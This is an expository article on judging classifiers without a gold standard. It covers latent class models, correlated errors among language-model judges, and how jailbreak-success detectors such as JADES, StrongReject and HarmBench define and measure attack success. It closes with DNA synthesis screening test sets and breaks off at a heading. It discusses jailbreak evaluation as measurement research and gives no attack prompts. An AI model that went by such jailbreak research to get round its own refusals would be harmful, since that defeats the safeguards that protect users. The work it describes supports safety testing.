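The formulas treat all the covariance as a result of accuracy, so the two detectors that err together look better than they are. C looks worse than it is because it lacks the extra agreement. The apparent gap between B and C grows from 0.05 to 0.20. If C had been better than B, with a J of 0.75, the shared errors would still have made B look better.

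The prevalence estimate can also shift. If the shared errors are spread evenly over both classes, a full fit gives a prevalence of 32% and J values of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.57. These values are wrong but reproduce all seven observed numbers exactly, so the organiser could not detect the error from the data.

Pepe and Janes demonstrate the problem on real data. They fitted the model to the results of three hearing tests on 666 subjects without using the available gold standard, then used the gold standard to check the model's estimates.

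| | Latent class estimate | Value from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 54% | 42% |
| Test 1, sensitivity and specificity | 84%, 87% | 66%, 60% |
| Test 2, sensitivity and specificity | 76%, 87% | 63%, 64% |
| Test 3, sensitivity and specificity | 90%, 69% | 75%, 46% |

The tests were poor, but the model's estimates made them look fairly good. For the 207 subjects with three positive results, the model estimated a 99% probability of hearing impairment, but only 63% had it. For the 162 with three negative results, it estimated a probability of less than 1%, but 23% had it.

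Tests can make the same errors even when they have no common design. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (2024) mentions tests that measure the same biomarker, but also tests that all become more sensitive as a disease becomes more severe. These tests are all more likely to miss a mild case. Similarly, hate speech detectors from rival companies might all miss the same coded insult, even if they were trained on different data.

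### Replies to the critics

Latent class models have defenders, and medical researchers often have few alternatives. In a 1988 review, Walter and Irwig cited a finding that about a third of medical articles on diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* (2013), which compares ways of identifying a genetic variant, argues that independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption. It adds that with more than three tests, researchers can include correlation terms and check whether the model fits better. The study found no convincing evidence of correlated errors, which is plausible for laboratory methods that fail for different chemical reasons.

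However, researchers can use this check to detect that independence fails and still not know which correction to use. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that with a small number of tests, models that assume different kinds of dependence between tests may fit the data almost equally well but give different error rates. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review on the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports this problem with ten or fewer tests.

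Correction terms can also quickly add more unknowns than the data can determine. Four detectors provide fifteen numbers, and the basic model has nine unknowns. Each of the six pairs of detectors could share misses and share false alarms, so allowing for full dependence between pairs adds twelve more unknowns, for a total of 21. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes this shortage and presents an algorithm that keeps the number of unknowns down.

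Another way is to decide beforehand which tests can share errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* evaluates four tests for an infection in sheep and goats. Two of them measure the same biological process, so the researchers allowed those two to share errors. They also allowed the other two to share errors, but assumed the two pairs were independent of each other. Veterinary researchers can justify such choices because they know what each test reacts to, but organisers comparing commercial classifiers may not know which data or base models two products share.

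*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) applies correction terms of this kind to panels of language models. It models the dependence between judges explicitly and criticises simpler schemes in which only known groups of judges share errors. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) instead drops the independence assumption, because language models share training text, benchmarks and alignment methods. Without that assumption, the counts determine only a range for each error rate. The ranges may be too wide for choosing between two products, but they don't depend on a guess about how the models fail.

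The most convincing remedy is to obtain true labels for some items. According to the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up paper that having a gold standard for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. In the example above, an organiser who labelled 300 random comments would expect A and B to both be wrong on about 13 of them, compared with 4 if their errors were unrelated. Obtaining true labels is only possible if people accept some labels for the category as correct, and rarer categories require larger random samples.

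### How often language models make the same mistakes

Panels of AI judges are a natural use for the Dawid-Skene algorithm, since several models can grade the same answers cheaply. Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choice.

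Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this must come from the questions, because an attractive wrong option can mislead any model or person. Conditional independence fails whatever the cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure on legal questions, where models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

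These percentages do not apply to yes-or-no verdicts, because two detectors that are both wrong about an item must have given the same answer. For these verdicts, how often the detectors are wrong on the same items matters, and the correlation between their errors measures this. In the example above, A and B have an error correlation of about 0.30 once they share errors, and the measured values for language models are often higher.

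Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

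Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.39, the average error rate of nine judges varies from sample to sample as much as that of about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this equivalent number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72% of items, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's algorithm and votes weighted by accuracy, but neither closed more than 11% of the gap. The algorithm cannot detect a mistake that most of the judges make.

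Some of those mistakes may be reasonable judgments on ambiguous items. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed, and a model that sides with 45 annotators against 55 counts as wrong. If several models prefer the same minority reading, their errors are highly correlated even though that reading is defensible. But the shortage of independent votes also appeared in a separate test on pairs of responses, where the panel was much more accurate, so ambiguous items are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

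Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked model judges which of two responses was better. The main panel was five small models with publicly available weights, each used with two prompts. The average error correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three much stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

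A latent class model would badly overestimate the accuracy of those three judges. The organisers randomised the order of the two responses, so each class contains about half the items. If each judge is 92% accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.56, the covariance of their verdicts is about 0.218, compared with 0.176 if their errors were independent. The model then fits the data perfectly but estimates an accuracy of nearly 97%, which implies an error rate of about 3% when the true rate is 8%.

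A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. The majority vote of the three strong judges was right on 93.3% of the pairs, slightly above their average. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It is a better guide to how much confidence the agreement deserves. They drew repeated samples of 100 pairs from one part of their data. A test that treated all 1,000 votes of the ten-judge panel as separate evidence found a significant difference in 28% of samples where a test based on the 100 pairs did not. On mathematics questions, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

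Choosing strong judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Their average error correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three models from Google. The error correlation between a strong judge and a small open model was only 0.07. Adding a weaker but different judge may therefore help an organiser estimate error rates more than adding a third leading model would. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share.

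Comparing these correlations with those from other tasks requires care. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But a forecasting error is the difference between a probability and an outcome, and all three models forecast the same outcomes, which can itself make their errors correlate. Two forecasters who answer 60% to every question have perfectly correlated errors even if neither knows the other's methods. The comparison with people is informative only if the human studies calculated errors the same way.

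### The estimated class may be the wrong one

Even when the detectors' errors are independent, a latent class model estimates how well each detector identifies whatever they all respond to. For example, both tuberculosis tests react to infection with the bacterium, whether or not the person is ill. Hui and Walter's estimate of 2.7% for the school district is therefore more plausibly the share of people infected than the share with the disease. Checking the tests against confirmed patients could not reveal this, because people who are ill are normally infected too.

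Pepe and Janes list among the general criticisms of the method that the accuracy of a test is not well defined if doctors have no clinical definition of the disease. In the journal version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they ask researchers to justify their assumptions about shared errors partly from a clear definition of the disease. Corrada-Emmanuel accepts a similar limit for the alarm, which may sound because a detector is bad or because the test has no correct answer key.

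For hate speech the gap can be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments contain a slur, of which 60 are hateful and 40 are friendly, and another 40 comments are hateful without a slur. Three detectors each flag 95% of the comments with a slur, whether hateful or friendly, and 1% of the others, and their errors are unrelated. The model estimates a prevalence of 10%, and a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% for each detector. These estimates are correct for comments with slurs, but each detector catches only 57% of the hateful comments. Because hateful comments also make up 10% of the total, an organiser who knew their true prevalence would still not notice the error.

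Adding a fourth detector that flags exactly the 100 hateful comments does not change the estimated class, because the other three still define it. The fourth detector flags only 60 of the 100 comments with slurs, so its estimated sensitivity is 60% and it ranks last.

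## Telling a different definition from a mistake

The detector that ranked last in the slur example made no mistakes, but the other three followed a different rule. The four could have disagreed on just as many comments if they had shared a rule and some had misapplied it. To tell these two causes apart, organisers have to change the detectors' input and see which verdicts change, or ask people to judge the same items.

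Detectors of harmful AI responses are a good test case. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get an answer anyway. Researchers try thousands of jailbreaks and use automatic detectors, often called evaluators or judges, to decide which ones worked. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which the jailbreak succeeded.

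Few of these studies define success precisely. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the success criterion, which states what kind of response counts, from the judge, which only approximates it. They argue that a judge's accuracy is meaningless without a criterion, because accuracy means agreement with the criterion. A precise criterion can still be a bad one. In their example, a researcher defines an undesirable response as one containing the word "hibiscus". A text search would apply that definition perfectly, but the results would not measure safety.

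### Six rules for a successful jailbreak

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six detectors that recur in jailbreak research. Their rules differ considerably.

| Detector | When it counts a response as a success |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | A specially trained classifier recognises the harmful behaviour in the response |
| JailbreakBench | A language model gives a single overall verdict under a fixed set of instructions |
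| JailbreakRadar | The response is relevant, adds something of substance, and provides some of the requested information or expresses willingness to |
| StrongReject | The response is not a refusal, and is specific and convincing enough |
| JADES | The response answers enough of the weighted sub-questions into which a language model has divided the request |
| JailMeter | The relevant parts of the response match the harmful intent and form a sufficiently complete answer |

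A response that offers to help and then gives one relevant fact could pass JailbreakRadar's test and fail JailMeter's without either detector being wrong.

### Tests that separate the causes

Some detectors disagree simply because they did not judge the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreak methods. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one. For the second, they judged a single response. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The study used the same judge for both methods but defined success for a request differently.

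Once the inputs match, organisers can give every detector the same written policy and count the disagreements that remain. A sharp fall in disagreements would suggest that the detectors had been using different rules. Those that remain could be mistakes or could result from ambiguous wording in the policy.

The rate at which trained people disagree indicates how much disagreement to expect between detectors. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested how well leading models resist jailbreaks on weapons and cyberattacks. They wrote detailed labelling rules, and their five annotators practised on ten shared examples before labelling 600 responses. Two annotators independently labelled a fifth of the sample and reached a kappa of 0.80. Given the share of successful jailbreaks in the sample, this means they disagreed on roughly one response in ten. Two detectors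 that received the same rules and disagreed at a similar rate would be about as consistent as the trained annotators.

A fuller test crosses several policies with several detectors. Take two language models, A and B, and two policies. The strict policy counts only complete, usable answers as successes, and the broad one counts any real help. Each model judges the same 1,000 responses under each policy, with these invented results:

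| Comparison | Responses with different verdicts |
|---|---|
| Model A, strict policy against broad policy | 150 |
| Model B, strict policy against broad policy | 146 |
| Strict policy, model A against model B | 40 |
| Broad policy, model A against model B | 50 |

Changing the policy changes about three times as many verdicts as changing the model. If one research group used model A with the strict policy and another used model B with the broad one, most of their disagreements would come from the definitions.

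Crossing policies can also reveal mistakes without a reference standard. Every complete answer also counts as some help, so a model that flags a response under the strict policy but not under the broad one has misapplied at least one of them. If changing the policy has almost no effect, the two policies may be equivalent for these responses, or the model may be applying some other rule whichever policy it is given. The hibiscus rule would be a good control, because a model that follows written policies should flag every response containing that word and no others.

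Neither test works on a detector that takes no instructions, such as HarmBench's classifier. For these detectors, the direction of the disagreements can suggest whether the definitions differ. If one definition is simply stricter, nearly all the disputed items should be ones that only the looser detector flags, as with Young's sycophancy traces. As in that case, though, a detector that often overlooks successes would produce the same pattern.

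If two detectors disagree in both directions, one is not simply stricter than the other. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) applied three detectors to responses from three small open-weight models. One counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. Another is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is Qwen3-30B, a language model that follows StrongReject's scoring instructions. The table gives the success rates for two of the eight jailbreak methods, each tried on 150 combinations of request and model.

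| | Search for refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 with StrongReject's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jailbreak method | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Another jailbreak method | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |

The classifier gives a far higher success rate than Qwen3 in the upper row and a far lower one in the lower row. Some of the gap in the upper row may arise because the detectors selected differently from several responses. The method in the lower row produced one response per request, so all three detectors evaluated the same text. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the detectors may define success differently or be influenced by a response's style. They conclude that disagreement alone does not show which detector is wrong, and that finding the mistakes would require independent labels for individual responses.

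People can sometimes settle the matter quickly by reading the responses. When the researchers read 50 responses behind the high rates in the upper row, they found that 31 merely restated the request, which nobody would call harmful help. A search for refusal phrases applies its own rule correctly when it passes these responses, because they contain no refusal, so the fault is in the choice of rule.

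How much such a check can settle depends on how people do it. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent one model 50 requests, 100 times each, and asked whether any of the 100 answers to each request was a success. The phrase search found a success for 100% of requests, the classifier for 80% and Qwen3 for 50%. A manual reading gave about 42%, close to Qwen3's figure, but the researchers call this reading informal because the reader used no written criteria. A second reader with a different idea of success could have reached a figure closer to the classifier's.

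### Mu's comparison

Mu ran the six detectors on two sets of responses with human labels. JailbreakQR contains 400 responses from four models, including refusals. Three people labelled each response as failed, partially successful or successful, and the majority vote set the final label. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.823. JailMeter-Eva contains 330 responses from one model, GPT-4o mini, and excludes refusals. Of these, 73 are labelled successful and 257 failed.

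Five of the detectors rely on a general language model. Mu gave all five the same one, a version of Qwen without the safety training that would make it refuse to read harmful text. HarmBench ran with its own classifier. Sharing a model removes one cause of disagreement, but it also means that some detectors differed from their released versions.

JADES had the highest accuracy (92.3%) and F1 (92.5%) on JailbreakQR. It flagged 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes, which is its false positive rate. StrongReject followed with an accuracy of 89.5% and an F1 of 89.8%, then HarmBench with 88.3% and 88.5%. JailbreakBench had the lowest F1, at 81.2%.

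The order was broadly the same on JailMeter-Eva. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Failed jailbreaks flagged (of 257) | Successful jailbreaks missed (of 73) | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 89.3% | 10 | 6 | 77 |
| StrongReject | 93.0% | 85.0% | 15 | 8 | 80 |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 69.6% | 30 | 18 | 85 |

In these figures, the false positive rates are 3.9% for JADES, 5.8% for StrongReject and 11.7% for JailbreakBench. JailbreakBench made three times as many errors as JADES, but its implied attack success rate is 26%, close to 23% for JADES and 22% from the human labels, because most of its false alarms and misses cancel out. A researcher who compared only the success rates would barely notice the difference between the detectors.

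Mu concludes that a detector's design matters even when the underlying model is the same, and that detectors with a structured procedure agree better with people. The numbers support the first claim well, but they don't show how much of the difference between detectors comes from mistakes, because each design combines a definition with a method of applying it. JADES divides a request into sub-questions, which may help the model read a long response carefully, but its weights and threshold also determine how much of an answer counts as success. Running JADES's procedure with JailMeter's definition, and vice versa, would separate the effect of the procedure from that of the definition.

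### Whether a partial answer counts

Mu had to merge JailbreakQR's three human labels into two to score yes-or-no verdicts, and counted "partially successful" responses as positive. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a model gives away anything harmful, but someone who worries only about complete instructions would count those responses as negative.

Whether partial answers count as successful affects a large share of the data. JADES's published rates imply that about 210 of the 400 responses are positive under Mu's rule. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), which checks existing labels against a stricter definition, counts 77 successful jailbreaks in JailbreakQR. If those 77 are all the responses labelled fully successful, the attack success rate is about 53% when partial answers count and 19% when they don't.

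JADES flagged about 200 responses. Under the strict rule, at most 77 of those flags could be right, so its false positive rate would rise from 5.8% to at least 38%, even though its verdicts would be the same. JADES could be adjusted to the strict rule because it returns a score and also gives a threshold of 0.75 for full success, but a detector that returns only yes or no could not be adjusted this way.

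Mu's rule also fits JADES especially well, because Mu's threshold of 0.25 is JADES's own boundary between failed and partially successful responses. JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer, so some partial answers that it rejects by design may be counted as misses.

The group behind JADES built the JailbreakQR set, and the group behind JailMeter built JailMeter-Eva. Mu points out that a detector and labels from the same group may reflect the same assumptions about what counts as success, and therefore gives more weight to results that hold on both sets. JADES's first place on JailMeter-Eva is better evidence for it than its result on JailbreakQR, because a rival group labeled JailMeter-Eva. Its lead over StrongReject is only 7 responses on JailMeter-Eva and 11 on JailbreakQR, so labeling a few borderline responses differently could erase it.

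*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* re-examines responses labeled as successes and rejects those that are factually wrong, irrelevant or badly structured. It calls each rejection an "issue", which it carefully defines as a disagreement with the original label, not a proven error. It found no issues among the 77 responses from JailbreakQR. However, because it re-examined only responses labeled as successes, it could not have found any that were wrongly labeled as failures.

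### The bias in reviewing only disputed items

Adjudication is the usual way to settle disagreements between a detector and a human label. Reviewers examine each disputed item and assign it a final label, but they never see the mistakes that the detector and the label share.

Suppose a detector and the human labels are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, and 60 of these errors are the same.

| | Human label right | Human label wrong |
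|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 860 | 40 |
| Detector wrong | 40 | 60 |

The detector and the human labels disagree on 80 items, so the detector at first appears to be wrong on 8% of items. The reviewers then resolve every disagreement correctly. They correct 40 human labels and confirm 40 detector errors, so the detector now appears to be wrong on only 4%. Its true error rate is 10%. The review reduces the number of wrong labels from 100 to 60, but it makes the estimate of the detector's error rate less accurate.

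This bias favours detectors that make the same mistakes as the labellers. Another detector might be wrong on 80 items and share 10 of these errors with the original labels. If reviewers then judge all of its disputed items correctly, it appears to be wrong on 70 and looks worse than the first detector, although it makes fewer mistakes. The remedy is again to review a random sample of undisputed items. For the first detector, reviewers who checked 200 of the 920 undisputed items would expect to find about 13 wrong labels.

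The same question arises for the AI Security Leaderboard. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic detector with the human labels on the 600 responses and found 84 disagreements. In 74 of them, the human had labelled the response a successful jailbreak and the detector had not classified it as one. The other 10 were the reverse. Reviewers then relabelled all 84, seeing only the request and the response, not the detector's verdict or the first label. They overturned 18 of the human labels, 16 from the group of 74 and 2 from the group of 10.

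The first labels included five successful jailbreaks against GPT-5.5, all of which the detector had missed. The reviewers reclassified all five as failed jailbreaks, which left no successful ones against GPT-5.5 in the sample.

Across all models, agreement between the detector and the labels rose from 86% to 89%. The share of successful jailbreaks that the detector missed fell from 28.5% to 23.6%, and its false positive rate fell from 2.9% to 2.3%. But nobody reviewed the other 516 responses, so the review could only lower the detector's error count. If reviewers had overturned 18 of those 516 labels (3.5%), agreement would have returned to 86%.

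A rough estimate suggests that some wrong labels remain. By the d/2 rule, two annotators who disagree on a tenth of responses have an average error rate of at least 5%, which would mean at least 30 wrong labels among the 600. The review found 18, so at least 12 would remain among the undisputed responses, and the detector's error rate would be about 13% instead of 11%. This would not change the leaderboard's main comparison, in which researchers found numerous reliable jailbreaks for two models and none for two others.

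### Why F1 rankings need more labels

Reviewers can tell which of two detectors is more accurate by correctly labelling only the items on which the detectors disagree, because on every other item both are right or both are wrong. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows that these labels are not always enough to tell which detector has the higher F1.

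Their example has ten items, of which four are truly positive. One detector says yes and the other no to three items, only one of which is positive. Both say yes to three other items and no to the remaining four. The cautious detector, which says no to the disputed items, is right on two of the three and is therefore more accurate overall. Which detector has the higher F1 depends on how many of the other three positive items are among those both detectors say yes to.

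| Location of the other three positives | F1 of the detector that says yes | F1 of the cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| Among the items that both flag | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Among the items that neither flags | 0.20 | 0 |

The ranking reverses even though the disputed labels and the prevalence stay the same. F1's denominator depends on how many items a detector flags, so a correct flag shared by both detectors can raise their scores by different amounts. If the two detectors flag the same number of items, their denominators are equal and the disputed labels alone determine the ranking.

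The researchers then checked pairs of classifiers for tasks such as predicting diabetes and recognising malware, with 500 items in each test. In the data reserved for confirmation, about 21% of pairs were still undecided after all the disputes had labels, meaning that either classifier could have been ahead by more than 0.01. Knowing the prevalence reduced this to about 11%. Choosing a classifier at most 0.01 behind the other took about 75 labels per pair on average, including about 55 for the disputes. The method assumes that the labels are correct, and its guarantee covers only the items in the test.

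### When trained people still disagree

Adjudication works if the policy determines an answer that a careful reader can find. If careful readers still disagree, the adjudicator's label is just another opinion. In 2021, Gordon and colleagues addressed this problem in toxic comment classification by separating raters' stable opinions from their mistakes, so that a classifier's score would reflect how often people would object to its decisions.

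*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement about whether AI output is safe. A majority vote treats them alike, but each has its own remedy. An annotator may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's request when the instructions ask about the model's response. Better training can fix that. The policy may be unclear, as when it prohibits "offensive language" without saying whether teachers may quote it, and then the policy needs to be revised. Annotators may also hold different values, and no training or rewording will make them agree, so someone has to decide how to take the different views into account.

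The researchers fitted a simple model to each annotator's past labels to find out which rule that annotator follows. They compiled 483 concepts related to safety, such as ammunition, and marked which ones were present in each text. The fitted model shows which concepts lead an annotator to label a text unsafe. The concepts describe only what a text mentions, so two annotators whose models differ should differ in how they judge the same content. Organisers of an intercomparison could also use the method on detectors, since the researchers first tested it on language models that acted as annotators.

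The fitted models predicted more than 80% of the language models' labels. Whether that accuracy is impressive depends on how often the annotators said "safe", because always predicting "safe" would also be right most of the time if unsafe texts were rare. The labels that a fitted model gets wrong may be mistakes by the annotator, or they may follow from a consideration outside the 483 concepts.

Sometimes a single rater finds both answers defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how a forced choice can then distort the results. Suppose ten people judge whether a comment is toxic. Two think only "yes" is reasonable, three think only "no" is, and five think both are. If those five choose "no" when forced to pick, the comment gets two votes for "toxic". If they choose "yes", it gets seven. The majority label therefore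 depends on which answer the five pick, even though they hold the same view of the comment in both cases.

Guerdan and colleagues express this as

O = F × E × θ*

Here θ* contains the share of raters who consider each set of answers reasonable, E contains the chance of slips, F describes how raters choose when they accept more than one answer, and O contains the shares of "yes" and "no" that researchers observe. A detector can match the raters on which answers are reasonable for every comment and still disagree with their labels because it chooses differently when both answers are reasonable.

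This can lead organisers to select the wrong detector. In a March 2025 preprint, Guerdan and colleagues report an experiment with five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The usual comparison with single labels selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. Their performance measure allows for several reasonable answers, so their method's advantage is unsurprising, but the size of the gap shows that the choice of method matters.

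They recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. Such ratings would help organisers decide which disagreements are mistakes. If hardly any rater accepts a detector's answer, that answer is probably a mistake. If two detectors disagree about a comment but most raters accept both answers, it may be that neither detector is wrong. Existing collections usually contain only forced choices, so organisers would have to gather new ratings or make assumptions about how people choose.

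Even with such ratings, it can be hard to tell whether annotators disagree because a policy is unclear or because their values differ. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that AI output should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Annotators may disagree about a response because these words are vague, but making them more precise means deciding what equality requires, and annotators may disagree about that too.

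## Turning agreement into a partial reference: screening of DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA have to accept or refuse orders every day, even where experts disagree about what is dangerous. A researcher sends a sequence as a text file and receives the physical DNA, which laboratories use to develop diagnostic tests, improve crops and study basic biology. The same service could supply part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, so many companies run each order through screening software. According to Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, when the software flags an order, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decides whether to make the DNA.

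Nobody has a complete list of correct verdicts for testing this software. Instead, an industry consortium and a US government laboratory have each built a partial reference, which is a test set where some items have accepted labels and the rest are ungraded.

### Organisms and functions

The software searches for "sequences of concern". Under US guidance from 2023, a sequence of concern is one whose closest match belongs to an organism or toxin on a government control list, unless the same sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism. A company can apply this rule with a database search, but the organism a sequence matches is often a poor guide to the sequence's danger. Most of the DNA in a listed bacterium or fungus poses no hazard, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report on workshops that the Engineering Biology Research Consortium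 (EBRC) held with companies, researchers and officials. Some sequences from unlisted organisms can also contribute to harm.

In a 2024 framework, the US government therefore asked companies to widen the definition by October 2026 to include sequences from any organism that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on applying this standard had not appeared. In November the White House replaced the framework with a new policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the policy makes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement laboratory, responsible for the list and the algorithm that determine what is of concern.

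Function is harder to define than origin. A gene may be linked to disease only because the microbe cannot live without it. At the EBRC workshops, 40 participants rated from 1 to 5 how much various features should affect the level of concern. The scale of the possible harm averaged 4.4 and the type of harm 4.3, while the strength of the evidence averaged only 3.2. EBRC considers it unlikely that everyone will ever agree on the risk of every sequence.

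### Four tools and four categories

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, set up a working group to build a prototype test set in 2023. Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues (2024), in *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, describe how the working group ran four screening tools on sequences from a public database. The sequences came from one group of viruses, one of bacteria and one of fungi. Each developer ran its own tool with the default methods.

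The tools' outputs were not directly comparable. Some tools flagged a sequence from a regulated organism unless there was evidence that it was harmless, and others cleared it unless there was evidence that it was dangerous. The working group therefore translated each output into one of three verdicts: flag, clear, or neither. It then combined the four tools' verdicts as follows.

| Verdicts of the four tools | Category in the test set |
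|---|---|
| At least one flags, none clears | Flag |
| At least two clear, none flags | No flag |
| None flags and none clears, and the sequence is unique to a regulated pathogen | Optional flag |
| At least one flags and at least one clears, and discussion does not settle the matter | Undetermined |

One tool can put a sequence in the "flag" category if no other tool clears it, but clearing a sequence requires two tools. The requirements differ because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. A company that ships a controlled sequence without a licence can break export law and could supply someone dangerous. An unnecessary flag takes up a reviewer's time, although too many can tire reviewers until they let a dangerous order through.

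Requiring two clearances gives good protection if the tools make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each tool wrongly clears 2% of dangerous sequences. One tool alone would clear 20 in 1,000, but only about 2 in 1,000 would be wrongly cleared by at least two of the four tools. A flag from any other tool would still keep those out of the "no flag" category. The protection is weaker if two tools rely on the same mislabelled database entry. According to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, the taxonomic databases contain many inaccurate or ambiguous labels, so they cannot directly serve as a standard.

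The "flag" category is less reliable evidence of danger, because one tool's mistaken flag stands whenever the other three have no basis for clearing the sequence. A company that does not flag such a sequence has screened less cautiously than one of the four tools, but it may still be right.

### Agreement that a sequence is unresolved

The working group reports how often the tools gave consistent judgments and how many of those judgments were "optional". The last column below is calculated from these figures.

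| Group | Consistent judgments | "Optional" share of the consistent judgments | Share of all sequences with a firm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses | 100% | None | 100% |
| Bacteria | 88.9% | More than a third | Less than 60% |
| Fungi | 98.4% | Nearly five sixths | Just over 16% |

For the viruses, the tools flagged 99.87% of the sequences. The rest were database entries that were mislabeled or did not describe a real viral sequence.

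The tools gave consistent judgments more often for the fungal group than for the bacterial group, but a much smaller share of the fungal sequences received firm labels. For most of the fungal sequences, the tools agreed only in having no grounds to flag or clear them. Wheeler and colleagues attribute this to gaps in knowledge about what fungal genes do. Counting these cases as successes would credit the tools for a shared lack of evidence.

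Translating the tools' outputs into common verdicts also hides some disagreement. The more cautious tools tended to treat an "optional" sequence as suspect until shown to be harmless, while the more permissive ones treated it as acceptable until shown to be dangerous. One company might therefore send an order to a reviewer while another ships it, even though the prototype counts their tools as consistent. The prototype also counts the four tools as consistent when one flags a sequence and the other three abstain.

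The choice of groups probably made agreement easier. The consortium's database divides regulated organisms into 39 groups, and the working group picked three with few regulated organisms and little doubt about how to classify them. Agreement could be lower in groups where biologists dispute which species an organism belongs to.

The conflicts were more informative than the overall rates. In the bacterial group, the researchers sorted the 125 sequences that remained undetermined into 18 clusters. Two clusters involved open scientific questions about a gene's role in disease, and three contained poorly described sequences. The other 13 contained genes that many organisms share. The working group judged these genes to carry minimal risk, but their legal status was uncertain. A better detector cannot settle legal status, so the group planned to ask the US Commerce Department for rulings.

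Experts could examine the "optional" sequences one by one, but a single investigation can take several hours. The fungal group alone contained roughly 8,000 of them, which would take one specialist about 12 years at three hours each.

The consortium finished a larger "Bronze Standard" in September 2024 and began work on a "Silver Standard", for which more developers check the labels and the group tries to resolve the unsettled items. EBRC suggests using the firm labels in pass-or-fail tests and the unsettled items in anonymous comparisons that show where companies differ.

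EBRC also expects such comparisons to help developers reduce unnecessary flags. If five tools don't flag a sequence and a sixth does, the sixth tool's developer may feel more confident about dropping the flag, which saves work if the flag was a mistake. But the sixth tool could be the only one with up-to-date information, and once its developer has dropped the flag, the next comparison will show unanimous agreement. The organisers of key comparisons between measurement laboratories avoid this problem by not telling a laboratory in which direction its result deviates.

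### NIST's blinded comparison

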